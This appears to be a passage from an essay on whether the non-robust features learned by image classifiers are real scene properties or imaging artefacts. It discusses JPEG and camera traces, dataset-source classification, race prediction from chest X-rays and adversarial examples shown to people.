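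Buckner proposes a related test, in which a pattern passes if intervening on it can change other things. His migraine aura fails because treating it with medicine would change nothing in the forest. For photographs, this test is too strict if we intervene on the pixels. Editing a picture never changes the dog, even when the edit is to a plainly real property such as the shape of its ears. It makes more sense to intervene on the scene and look for an effect in the picture.

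The aura also shows why the first test is not enough. Buckner's auras would stop if someone covered the route so that the sunlight no longer flickered, so they do depend on something in the forest. Replacing the cyclist, the equivalent of changing the camera, would usually eliminate the aura too, but a light meter would still record the flicker. The aura is therefore Buckner's response to a property of the forest, the flicker.

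A pattern that vanishes with a new camera may still come from the scene. The new camera may be too coarse to record fine hair, or its software may smooth the hair away. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes software that reduced noise in pictures of Mars by combining many images, which strengthened whatever stayed in place. The moon Deimos was never in the same place twice, so the software filtered it out as noise. The scientists knew that Deimos was there and could adjust the program to recover it, but nobody has such knowledge about an unknown pattern in a dog's coat.

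A feature that still predicts after a change of camera is not conclusively a property of the scene either. Most digital cameras rely on demosaicing, so a trace of it could survive a switch from one brand to another. The second camera has to differ in the processing step that researchers suspect of producing the feature.

### Many networks and one set of photographs

The third test relies on agreement between independent methods, which social scientists call triangulation. Wimsatt calls it robustness, in a sense unrelated to adversarial robustness. His example is a table, whose edges people see and feel in the same places. Few illusions could fool sight and touch in the same way.

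The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Small dark bodies in blood platelets appear in the same arrangement under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work by entirely different physical processes. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if both instruments produced the same false picture.

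If the methods are independent and each has a probability p of indicating something that isn't there, the probability that all m of them do so is pᵐ. For example, three independent methods that each err this way 10% of the time will all err together in 1 in 1,000 cases.

Wimsatt stresses that methods can seem independent when they are not, and that even good researchers can take a long time to notice. His main example is a set of twelve mathematical models, by various biologists, of whether natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection even when the two acted in opposite directions. When Wade re-examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection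 look weaker. Every model included at least three of these assumptions and five models included all five, which largely explains why the models agreed.

Buckner recommends triangulation for neural networks, in which researchers would apply many machine-learning methods, with different settings, to the same data. If the same type of feature kept appearing, it would be less likely to be an artefact. He says this is complicated because researchers don't yet know which settings produce which features, so they don't know what to vary.

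The words "the same data" point to a more serious problem. Suppose there is no relevant difference between the dogs. Let c be the probability that the photographs share a trace that every network will learn, and let q be the probability that a network finds a similar pattern only because of a quirk of its own. If the quirks are independent, the probability that all n networks agree on the pattern is

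c + (1 − c) · qⁿ.

With c = 0.3 and q = 0.5, this probability is 65% for one network, about 32% for five, and 30% for fifty. Adding networks makes a shared quirk very unlikely, but the probability never falls below c, because comparing networks cannot expose a trace that is in all the images, however much the networks differ.

In *Mathematical Robustness*, Corfield (2008) quotes Wimsatt's definition, under which things are robust if people can detect, measure or derive them in a variety of independent ways. His example is Jupiter's moons, whose status was still in dispute when Galileo invited leading astronomers to look through his telescope. If twenty astronomers see the moons through one telescope, bad eyesight is an unlikely explanation, but they need a second telescope to check for a flaw in the lens. Similarly, when many networks detect the same feature in one dataset, the dataset itself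 could be responsible, and checking this requires an independent way to detect the feature.

Buckner's proposal is still useful for ruling out quirks, as Crawford and colleagues did by comparing networks with different starting weights. The comparison would be more informative if researchers also varied the photographs, for instance by training each network on pictures from a different camera and testing it on pictures from the other cameras.

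### A ripple in the coat

Suppose networks of ten different designs all rely on a faint ripple, in which brightness rises and falls every three pixels. Suppose also that the ripple is stronger in whippet pictures than in greyhound pictures, including held-out ones. The ripple then passes every check on prediction and is unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

The researchers photograph a whippet with a camera that is common at race meetings, clip its coat, and photograph it again with the same settings. They also photograph the unclipped dog from the same spot with a second camera, which has different processing and 20% more pixels across the same view. Finally, they compare hair from both breeds under a microscope. Four possible sources of the ripple would give different results:

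| Source of the ripple | After clipping | With the second camera | Under the microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands of hair as wide as the ripple | Weakens | Repeats every 3.6 pixels | Coats differ, with bands of the expected width |
| Processing in the first camera | Stays | Disappears | No relevant difference |
| Mown grass behind the dog | Stays | Repeats every 3.6 pixels | No relevant difference |
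| Hairs too fine for the sensor | Weakens | Repeats every 9 pixels | Coats differ, but the hairs are much closer together than the ripple |

If the bands of hair are responsible, the ripple is a property of the dog that the network detects and people overlook. If the grass is responsible, the ripple is a property of the scene but not of the dog, and it predicts the breed only because of where people photographed whippets. Changing the background while leaving the dog alone would test whether the grass is responsible.

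The very fine hairs are a less obvious case. Suppose they lie 0.75 pixels apart in the first camera's pictures. The sensor takes only one reading per pixel, which is too coarse to resolve them. Four hair spacings span exactly three pixels, so the readings repeat every three pixels and create a ripple that is not on the dog. In the second camera's pictures, the hairs are 0.9 pixels apart, so ten spacings span nine pixels and the ripple repeats every nine. The ripple is therefore three times as wide in the second camera's pictures, whereas a real band on the coat would be only 20% wider.

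The same effect produces the strange bands that sometimes appear on finely striped shirts in photographs. A network that learned the three-pixel ripple would tell the breeds apart because of a real difference in their coats, but it could fail if the photographer changed cameras or took a step closer to the dog.

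## Traces left by cameras, compression and dataset collection

Almost every photograph in a dataset collected from the web has gone through JPEG compression, often several times. The marks this leaves have nothing to do with the dog in a picture, but they could still predict its breed if whippet and greyhound pictures came from different websites.

### How JPEG marks a picture

A JPEG encoder divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from flat grey to a fine chequerboard, and calculates how much of each pattern the block contains. If p(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel, the coefficient for the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is

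F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ p(x, y) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16].

The sum runs over all 64 pixels, with x and y going from 0 to 7. C is 1/√2 for zero and 1 for any other number. This step loses no information, because the 64 coefficients determine the 64 pixels exactly. The encoder then discards information by dividing each coefficient by a step size and storing only the nearest whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

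Suppose a coefficient is −37 and its step is 16. The encoder divides to get about −2.3 and stores −2. A program that opens the file multiplies by 16 and gets −32, an error of 5. The factor of ¼ also applies when the program converts coefficients back into pixels, so this error changes no pixel by more than about 1.25 grey levels out of 255.

The other coefficients in the block have errors too. If all 64 had a step of 16, with errors spread evenly between −8 and 8, a typical pixel would be off by 4 or 5 grey levels. The actual error is usually smaller, because most coefficients for fine patterns are close to zero and lose little in rounding. Even so, compression can change pixels by about as much as the 4/255 that researchers usually allow an adversary on ImageNet.

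The rounding is easy to detect from the coefficients for one wave pattern across all of a picture's blocks, excluding those near zero, which is a multiple of every step. In an uncompressed photograph, about an eighth of these coefficients lie within 1 of a multiple of 16. After compression with a step of 16, nearly all of them do. They are not exact multiples because the program also rounds the pixel values, which typically shifts a coefficient by about 0.3. A website that used a step of 10 would have turned −37 into −40, and the coefficients in its pictures would cluster around multiples of 10 instead.

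The share of coefficients near multiples of 16 is therefore a feature. It would predict the breed almost perfectly if all the whippet pictures came from one of these websites and all the greyhound pictures from the other. It is also non-robust, because no coefficient is more than 8 away from a multiple of 16, and an adversary can move one coefficient in every block by 8 while changing each pixel by less than 2 grey levels.

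A network would rarely receive such clean clusters. Shrinking a photograph from 500 pixels wide to 224 makes each block about 3.6 pixels wide, and the coefficients no longer line up. Faint block edges and gaps in the fine detail might survive, but only an experiment can show whether networks respond to them.

### Reading the settings from a network's output

Ramos and colleagues looked for such traces in 47 encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. Twenty-four learned by matching pictures with captions, as OpenAI's CLIP did. Eleven learned from ImageNet labels and twelve from pictures alone.

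The team recompressed ImageNet images with one of six settings, which combined three fairly high quality levels with full or reduced colour resolution. They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's output. Guessing would be right a sixth of the time. With some caption-trained encoders, accuracy exceeded 80%, both for compression and for the amount of sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained on images alone generally retained the least information about this processing.

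Camera settings are harder to study, because nobody can change them after the shot and they often correlate with the subject. For example, a classifier may predict a long focal length only because it has detected a bird. The team therefore collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files recorded the settings, and made sure that no photographer's work was in both the training and the test set. They also blanked out the central 95% of each picture, leaving a thin border from which the encoders could no longer recognise the subject. Using the border alone, the classifier picked the right camera manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder and more than 30% of the time with some, compared with 11% for random guessing.

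People could still notice lighting or background blur in a border, so this result does not prove that the trace is invisible. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that subjects and settings are correlated in ordinary photographs.

The team's 730 matched pairs of photographs are cleaner evidence. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. This comes close to one of the three tests for a scene property, which changes the camera but not the scene. Each encoder was given one picture of a pair and had to find the other among many distractors. Every encoder did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the picture it was given. One encoder that was otherwise nearly perfect ranked the right picture first less than 85% of the time. Phones and older cameras also differ in visible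 ways, such as colour and depth of focus, which may explain part of the effect.

An encoder's output could contain a trace that doesn't affect how it classifies pictures. To check this, the team labelled each ImageNet test picture by a vote among the ten training pictures with the most similar outputs. The training pictures that shared the test picture's compression setting were all from the correct category in one condition and all from wrong categories in another. Accuracy depended strongly on whether the trace agreed with the label, especially for caption-trained encoders. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

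These conditions are extreme, since the team had to build a separate training set for every test picture. When they assigned the settings at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all the pictures had the same setting. So a trace seems to do little harm unless it correlates with the label.

### How strongly traces correlate with labels

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, examined whether such correlations exist in datasets commonly used to train networks. They measured the association between category and compression setting with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. It was 0.047 for the usual 1,000-category ImageNet and 0.067 for the full ImageNet, which has about 21,000 categories.

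These figures are small, and part of each is probably chance. The formula is

V = √(χ² / (n · (k − 1))),

where χ² measures how far the counts depart from independence, n is the number of pictures, and k is the number of compression settings or of categories, whichever is smaller. Even for unrelated variables, χ² is above zero in a finite sample. If there are fewer settings than categories, chance alone would give a V of about 0.028 for the usual ImageNet and 0.039 for the full collection. Without the chance part, the figures would be roughly 0.038 and 0.055. That still leaves a correlation in both, and a stronger one in the full collection.

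Networks trained on the full collection retained more information about compression, and compression affected their classifications more. But the two collections differ in many other ways, so the team also directly varied the correlation between compression setting and category. They assigned each of the 1,000 categories one of 22 compression settings. They recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, and trained a new network on each version.

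As p rose, the networks' outputs revealed more about compression, and also more about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the team had not tied these last three to the categories. Learning to use one faint trace apparently makes a network sensitive to others.

On ImageNet's ordinary validation pictures, accuracy hardly changed at low values of p and fell clearly at high ones. On validation pictures that the team had recompressed by the same rule as the training pictures, accuracy rose with p. When p is 100%, the compression setting alone narrows 1,000 categories to about 45. A researcher who tested only on held-out recompressed pictures would have concluded that the network was getting better at recognising objects.

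The team did a similar analysis of camera settings in LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. About 40 million of the picture files included the camera's settings, and software sorted their captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Exposure times differed between pictures of birds and kitchens, and apertures differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear.

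The team drew three sets of 6.4 million from these pictures, with a weakened, natural or strengthened link between topic and settings (V of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396). Networks trained on the strengthened set were the most easily misled by the camera and the worst at recognising subjects. A classifier's success at reading the settings from a network's output followed no clear pattern, so a network may retain a trace without relying on it much.

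### What blurring and greyscale remove

Stojnić's team also tested data augmentation by adding blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion to the usual random variations of an ImageNet network's training pictures. In the table, a "gap" is the difference in accuracy between the conditions where the trace helps and where it misleads. The camera gap comes from the matched pairs.

| Measure | Guessing | Usual variations | With blur, colour and greyscale |
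|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the compression setting | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Identifying the amount of resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Identifying the camera manufacturer | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Gap due to compression | – | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Gap due to resizing | – | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Gap due to the camera | – | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Accuracy on ImageNet categories | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% |

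The added variations roughly halved the gaps and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. The network also improved on pictures unlike those in its training set, for instance from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

The lost 0.9 points may overstate how much traces contribute to ordinary accuracy, because blur also removes fine hair and greyscale removes the colour of a coat, and both are real properties of the dog. The gain on sketches is ambiguous for the same reason, since a sketch has neither a compression history like a photograph's nor a realistically coloured coat.

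Stojnić and colleagues conclude that networks become sensitive to traces because the traces correlate with labels in the training data. The experiment with p shows that such a correlation is enough to cause this sensitivity, but I am less sure that it is necessary. The team trained another network on computer-generated pictures that all had the same compression setting, and it was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. They suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces from its own training pictures. A simpler possibility is that training on only one compression setting does not teach a network to ignore the others.

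### Which dataset did this picture come from?

Whole datasets might also differ in their traces. Researchers have studied this by training networks to identify which dataset a picture came from, but they disagree about what the networks use to do it.

Torralba and Efros introduced the task of identifying which dataset a picture came from in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of twelve datasets, and it identified the source of new pictures 39% of the time, compared with 8% by guessing. When they cropped the pictures to show only cars, a classifier chose correctly among five datasets 61% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Much of the difference between the datasets was visible. For example, one was skewed toward side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

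A network can still identify which dataset a picture came from, although datasets have since become much larger and more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a modern network on three datasets meant to cover the visual world broadly: YFCC (from Flickr), CC (from the wider web) and DataComp (from a general crawl of the web). It identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. When Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three pretend datasets, accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance, which shows that the network was not just memorising the training pictures.

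Liu and He tested whether compression or similar traces could explain the result by adding noise, blurring the pictures, changing the colours or reducing the resolution, in both training and test pictures. Accuracy stayed high, so they concluded that such traces were not the main factor. But they also found that a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4% accuracy, which is surprising if the task requires recognising what the pictures show.

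Two later teams took up the same three datasets and reached opposite conclusions. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, argue that the datasets differ mainly in what the pictures show and in the shapes of objects. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the accuracy to the pictures' original resolution. All three teams altered the pictures and trained new networks on them:

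| What the network received | Accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with strong blur | 78.1% | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4% | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Pictures rebuilt from a compact code | 77.4% | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Only the high frequencies | 79.2% | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Only the low frequencies | 70.4% | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
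| Maps of the type of object at each pixel | 69.8% | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| One-sentence captions, with no picture | 63.8% | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Pictures shrunk to 112 pixels, then enlarged to 224 | 70.9% | 84.2% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| Only the detail lost in resizing | 88.5% | 84.2% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |

The captions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in content. Another network generated them, and a sentence such as "a man rides a horse on a beach" doesn't record JPEG blocks. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds. The result for 32 by 32 pixel images also suggests a difference in content, because an 8-pixel block from a 500-pixel-wide picture would be only about half a pixel wide at that size.

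There is also strong evidence that networks use resolution to identify a picture's dataset. DataComp has many pictures about 100 pixels across, while CC has many of about 640. Software resizes both to 224 pixels before the network receives them, but enlarging a small picture leaves it smoother than shrinking a large one. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested their networks on artificial textures that depicted nothing. One network assigned 808 of 1,000 textures to DataComp when they were 100 pixels wide, but when they were 640 pixels wide it assigned only 226 to DataComp and 510 to CC.

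Their 88.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. To isolate the effects of resizing, they resized each picture to 224 pixels, resized it back and subtracted the original. The difference still includes the outlines of objects, so this method doesn't remove the content. A picture that starts at 100 pixels is enlarged in the first step and loses almost nothing, so a nearly blank difference reveals the original size. Shrinking to 112 pixels and enlarging again has a similar problem, because it discards real detail as well as traces.

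Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to measure the difference in content. They grouped the pictures into three clusters, without using source labels, based on the outputs of DINOv2, an encoder trained only on pictures. The clusters matched the datasets only 47% of the time, which they take to mean that the datasets differ little in content. I think this underestimates the difference. Clustering finds the most prominent groups in the pictures, such as people, buildings and food, and these need not match the datasets even if each dataset contains a distinctive mixture of them. A linear classifier trained with source labels on the same outputs reached 66.9%, although some of that could come from resolution.

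Both kinds of information seem to be present, and either can identify the dataset fairly well without the other. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure how much each contributes when both are available. The 63.8% accuracy from captions doesn't show how much a network given the full picture relies on content, since it may use an easier cue instead. The 7,000-weight network suggests that easy cues exist.

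### Equipment, habit and subject

A trace that identifies the dataset helps with recognising whippets only if it also correlates with that category, which can happen in three ways.

A trace can come from the equipment or software and predict the label only because of who supplied the pictures. GenImage, a collection for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, is an extreme example. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out that its real photographs come from JPEG files, while its generated pictures are PNG files, a format that discards nothing. A detector could therefore do well by recognising JPEG compression. One detection method seemed to improve when they compressed all the pictures heavily. About half of the improvement disappeared when they first saved every picture as a JPEG of the same quality, and nearly all of the rest came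 from a single image generator.

The pattern that long lenses leave in football pictures also comes from the equipment, but photographers choose these lenses because the players are far away. The pattern therefore carries information about the scene, whether or not it counts as an artefact. Its correlation with football should hold across websites and camera brands, but would fail for pictures that parents take with their phones at a children's match. X-ray settings can likewise carry information about a patient, because hospital staff adjust them to suit the patient.

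Researchers often group these two cases together. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* calls the tendency to photograph objects in similar ways "capture bias", and *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) applies the term to both the device and the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. The grouping makes sense for balancing a dataset, but it hides whether the pattern depends on anything in front of the camera.

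In the remaining case, the pattern is a real property of the scene, but its link to the label holds only in some places. Stojnić and colleagues mention earlier research that found an association between freight cars and graffiti in ImageNet. The graffiti is physically on the cars, and any decent camera would record it, but a network that relies on it will do badly in a country where railway companies clean their freight cars.

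All three correlations can fail on a new dataset, so a drop in accuracy there does not show which kind a network was using. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. For example, recompressing every picture with a randomly chosen setting would break most of the link between file format and label in GenImage, but it would leave the graffiti and most effects of a long lens, such as a blurred background.

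### How much of the non-robust signal is traces?

None of these studies measures how much of the non-robust signal consists of imaging traces. Ramos's and Stojnić's teams changed the compression or the camera, but did not search for the worst small change to each picture, as an adversary would. The dataset studies use a different label. Imaging traces and non-robust features also overlap only partly, because the small changes allowed to an adversary cannot undo some traces, such as the strongly blurred background from a long lens.

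The correlations in ImageNet allow a rough estimate of how much compression reveals about a picture's category. Picking one of 1,000 equally common categories takes about 10 bits of information. If ImageNet's files had 100 different compression settings, a Cramér's V of 0.038 would mean that the setting provides about 0.1 of those bits. The number of settings is my assumption, and the estimate grows in proportion to it. Still, compression alone is unlikely to explain why networks that learned only from relabelled pictures reached 64.4% accuracy on nine-category ImageNet. Other traces could also contribute, and resolution may matter more than compression.

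JPEG compression is an even less likely explanation for CIFAR-10, because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide and little of the block structure could have survived when the originals were shrunk. Saleknia and Sabokrou's results suggest that a trace of the original resolution could have survived, and this trace could help predict the class if, for example, pictures of frogs and trucks tended to start at different sizes.

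Li and colleagues found that non-robust features lost more than half of their usefulness for contrastive learning, which also hints that many of these features are traces. Such a loss would be expected of traces, because encoders that learn from pictures alone, several of them by related methods, retain the least information about compression and cameras. The evidence is weak, though, since contrastive learning may also discard faint patterns from the scene.

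Combining two existing experiments would give a better answer. Researchers could make two recompressed versions of every ImageNet picture, one using the compression setting of a random picture from the same category and the other using that of a random picture from any category. Both versions would lose about the same amount of fine detail, but only the second would break the link between compression and category. Researchers could then run the fixed-target relabelling experiment on each version and compare the scores on test pictures recompressed in the same way. The difference would show how much the link contributes, though it would probably be an underestimate because traces of the earlier compression may survive.

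## Scene properties that people cannot see

Any part of the non-robust signal that does not come from cameras or dataset collection may come from properties of the scene that people miss. Buckner gives the example of bird plumage. Most people's eyes have three types of colour-detecting cell, but tetrachromats, which include many animals and some people, have four. A patch of plumage that looks plain to most people may stand out to a tetrachromat bird, and may be what makes a mating display attractive.

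Suppose a bird's eyes have four types of cell, which respond to red, green, blue and ultraviolet light. Two patches of feathers both reflect 40% of the red light, 35% of the green and 30% of the blue, but one reflects 5% of the ultraviolet and the other 60%. Most people would see both patches as the same colour, but the bird would see a sharp boundary between them. The boundary is a property of the feathers. It would change if someone dyed them, and a spectrometer, which measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, would detect it.

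The comparison with image classifiers is imperfect, because a network trained on ordinary photographs receives only red, green and blue, stored in files that people can open. If people miss a pattern in those files, it is probably too faint or too fine for them to see, or it emerges only from a sum over thousands of pixels. Medical images are a good place to look for such patterns, because specialists have studied these images closely for decades, and the labels often come from patients' records rather than from what anyone can see in the picture.

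### Sex in retinal photographs

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues mention earlier studies in which networks predicted a patient's sex, age and smoking status from images of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A real difference in the tissue is plausible, since sex could affect the blood vessels or the shape of the eye.

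The camera can also leave predictive traces, such as the sharpening halo in the whippet pictures, but a trace cannot predict a label better than the camera setting that left it. If two clinics with different cameras contribute equal numbers of photographs, and women make up 60% of patients at one clinic and 40% at the other, a network that predicted sex from the camera alone would be right only 60% of the time. A much more accurate network must be using something else as well, provided that researchers have recorded all the relevant settings, which they can rarely be sure of in practice.

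Photographing the same patients with both cameras would test this directly. Researchers could then look for the difference in the tissue with an independent instrument, such as optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected light to image the layers of the retina in cross-section.

### Race in chest X-rays

Gichoya's team trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. They used three American collections, each with more than 220,000 images, and also tried other kinds of scan.

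They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). For a network that predicts whether a patient is Black, the AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen Black patient higher than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Where the study reports figures separately by race, the ones below are for Black patients.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
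|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection it was trained on | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays of patients with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas clipped, to hide bone density | 0.94–0.96 |

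The obvious explanations therefore account for little of the result. But in one control, a network trained on a dataset in which the races had the same distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may matter more than the other controls suggest, though balancing a dataset usually also leaves fewer images to learn from, which could lower the AUC too.

The team could not trace the signal to any one part of the picture. Networks usually performed nearly as well when given only a ninth of the image, and removing any single ninth made little difference. They also did well on images that contained only high frequencies, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Performance stayed above chance even on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, which keep only coarse detail.

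In this study, race is a social category that patients report themselves, so no X-ray shows it directly. A network can only detect something that correlates with it, such as a difference in bodies, illnesses, living conditions or how hospital staff took the X-ray.

### How much comes from the X-ray machine

Gichoya and colleagues had some evidence against the last of these. Networks trained on images from a single type of machine or hospital site still predicted race. In two of the collections, all patients went through the same imaging process, which the team assumed was independent of race.

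But staff can use the same machine differently for different patients. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) traced part of the signal for race to such differences, and found that correcting for them made diagnostic networks less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) names view position as a major contributor to that signal. The beam enters through the patient's back in one view and through the chest in the other, and the second view is common when a patient is too ill to stand.

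View position alone cannot explain an AUC of 0.97. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) lists the views in a set of X-rays by race. The beam entered through the back in 31.1% of the images of Black patients and 24.1% of those of White patients. A network that knew only the view could reach an AUC of

0.5 + (0.311 − 0.241) / 2 = 0.535.

Weak cues can add up, as the 400 weak features did, but reaching 0.97 would take nearly 300 independent settings, each as informative as this one. So either some other setting correlates with race far more strongly, or much of the signal comes from the patients.

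The image's brightness may matter more than the view. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods*, an earlier study identified race from the histogram alone, which counts the pixels at each brightness level and ignores their positions. A histogram depends on the patient's tissue, but also on the exposure and on how software adjusts the contrast, so this result narrows down the form of the signal but doesn't identify its source.

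In the 2023 study, researchers used a generative network to exaggerate whatever changed a classifier's prediction, then asked people to describe the result. As the predicted probability that a patient was Black rose, the ribs and other bones became more conspicuous and the collarbones sat lower relative to the top of the lungs. People can see these differences once they are exaggerated, and both could be anatomical. But exposure could also make bones more conspicuous, and posture or beam angle could change where the collarbones appear. The researchers also found a difference in upper lung volume. They cautioned that no racial difference in lung volume is known and that social and environmental factors may be responsible, but a difference with those causes would still be in the patient's chest.

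*RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe in words how two sets of medical images differ, concludes that mostly non-biological factors drive the prediction of race from X-rays. But a method that describes differences in ordinary language will tend to find the ones people already have words for, such as equipment and positioning, so it is poorly suited to ruling out a difference in the tissue that nobody has noticed.

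The signal may well have several sources. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), networks predicted race from magnetic resonance images of the heart, and still did so accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images. The networks relied mainly on areas outside the heart, including both fat under the patient's skin and image artefacts, which are not part of the patient.

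None of this shows that networks trained to diagnose disease rely on race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* found that diagnostic networks carried about as much information about race as a network trained on ImageNet did, and concluded that they had learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

### Invisible to experts does not mean non-robust

The X-ray networks detect something that experts cannot see, but this doesn't make their features non-robust in the formal sense. Gichoya's team added noise to the images, which lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurred them, which lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The team did not attack the networks by searching for the worst possible change to each image.

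The results for tiny images show why the difference matters. Averaging an image down from 320 by 320 pixels to 4 by 4 makes each new pixel the mean of 6,400 old ones. If each old pixel has independent noise of 10 brightness steps, the mean has noise of 10/80, or 0.125 steps. But an adversary who raises every old pixel by 4 steps also raises the mean by 4. A two-step difference in brightness between groups of patients could therefore be detectable despite heavy noise and still be non-robust. A twenty-step difference would be robust against the same adversary, yet radiologists might overlook it because the overall brightness of X-rays varies so much.

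The tetrachromat's boundary is also robust, at least for the bird, because 5% and 60% are far apart. These cases show that people can miss real properties, but not that the fragile features of image classifiers are among them.

### Non-robust features in medical images

Mouton and colleagues tested non-robust features directly by applying the relabelling method to five sets of medical images. Networks that learned only from these features reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, they reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each category so that common categories don't dominate.

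Robust features could have leaked into the PneumoniaMNIST score, as in the cat-and-dog example, because the labels were random and there are only two categories.

The researchers also tested networks on images with artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes in contrast, and reported the average across them.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
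|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard training | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial training | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), standard training | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial training | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The standard networks, which could use every feature, did better on ordinary images and far worse on corrupted ones. Mouton and colleagues attribute the fall to non-robust features. The fall does not show that these features were absent from the tissue, because blurring an image can hide a real property of a tumour.

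But blurring does remove real detail from a picture. Take a pattern of light and dark bands that repeats every p pixels. A Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, leaves a fraction

exp(−2π²σ² / p²)

of the pattern's contrast, where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. With σ = 1, bands that repeat every 16 pixels keep 93% of their contrast, while bands that repeat every 3 pixels keep only 11%. The figures are the same whether the bands are rows of cells or marks left by compression. A pathologist with a badly focused microscope would also lose fine structure that is really on the slide.

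Adversarial training also exposes a network to small changes in pixel values, and many mild corruptions are changes of this kind. So the robust networks would probably have an advantage on corrupted images even if every non-robust feature came from the tissue. Mouton's team acknowledge that training on corrupted images might narrow the gap and tests on independently collected images would be useful.

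PneumoniaMNIST was an exception to the general result. Adversarial training did not give the best accuracy on its corrupted images, and the network trained only on non-robust features still did well on them. Features that an adversary can reverse may therefore survive corruption that was not designed to reverse them.

Results for each corruption would be more informative than an average. If accuracy fell sharply after mild recompression, which leaves most tissue detail intact, traces would be a likely explanation. If it fell only with blur, either traces or tissue detail could be the source. Scanning the same slides on two different machines would be a better test. The images in this experiment were only 32 pixels wide, so they had already lost much of the slides' finest detail. Larger images might contain more of the disputed features.

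### Showing altered pictures to people

Small image alterations that fool networks should not be called "imperceptible" if people respond to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by showing them altered photographs only briefly. They first added a layer to each of ten convolutional networks to imitate the blur at the edges of human vision, then altered photographs to fool all ten networks at once. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast random patterns, and had to choose between two categories such as "cat" and "dog".

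Any damage to a briefly flashed picture could cause errors, so as a control the researchers flipped each alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the alteration's strength but misaligns it with the picture. People made more mistakes with the original alterations than with the flipped ones. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks classified it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of categories, people chose the networks' classification more often than chance.

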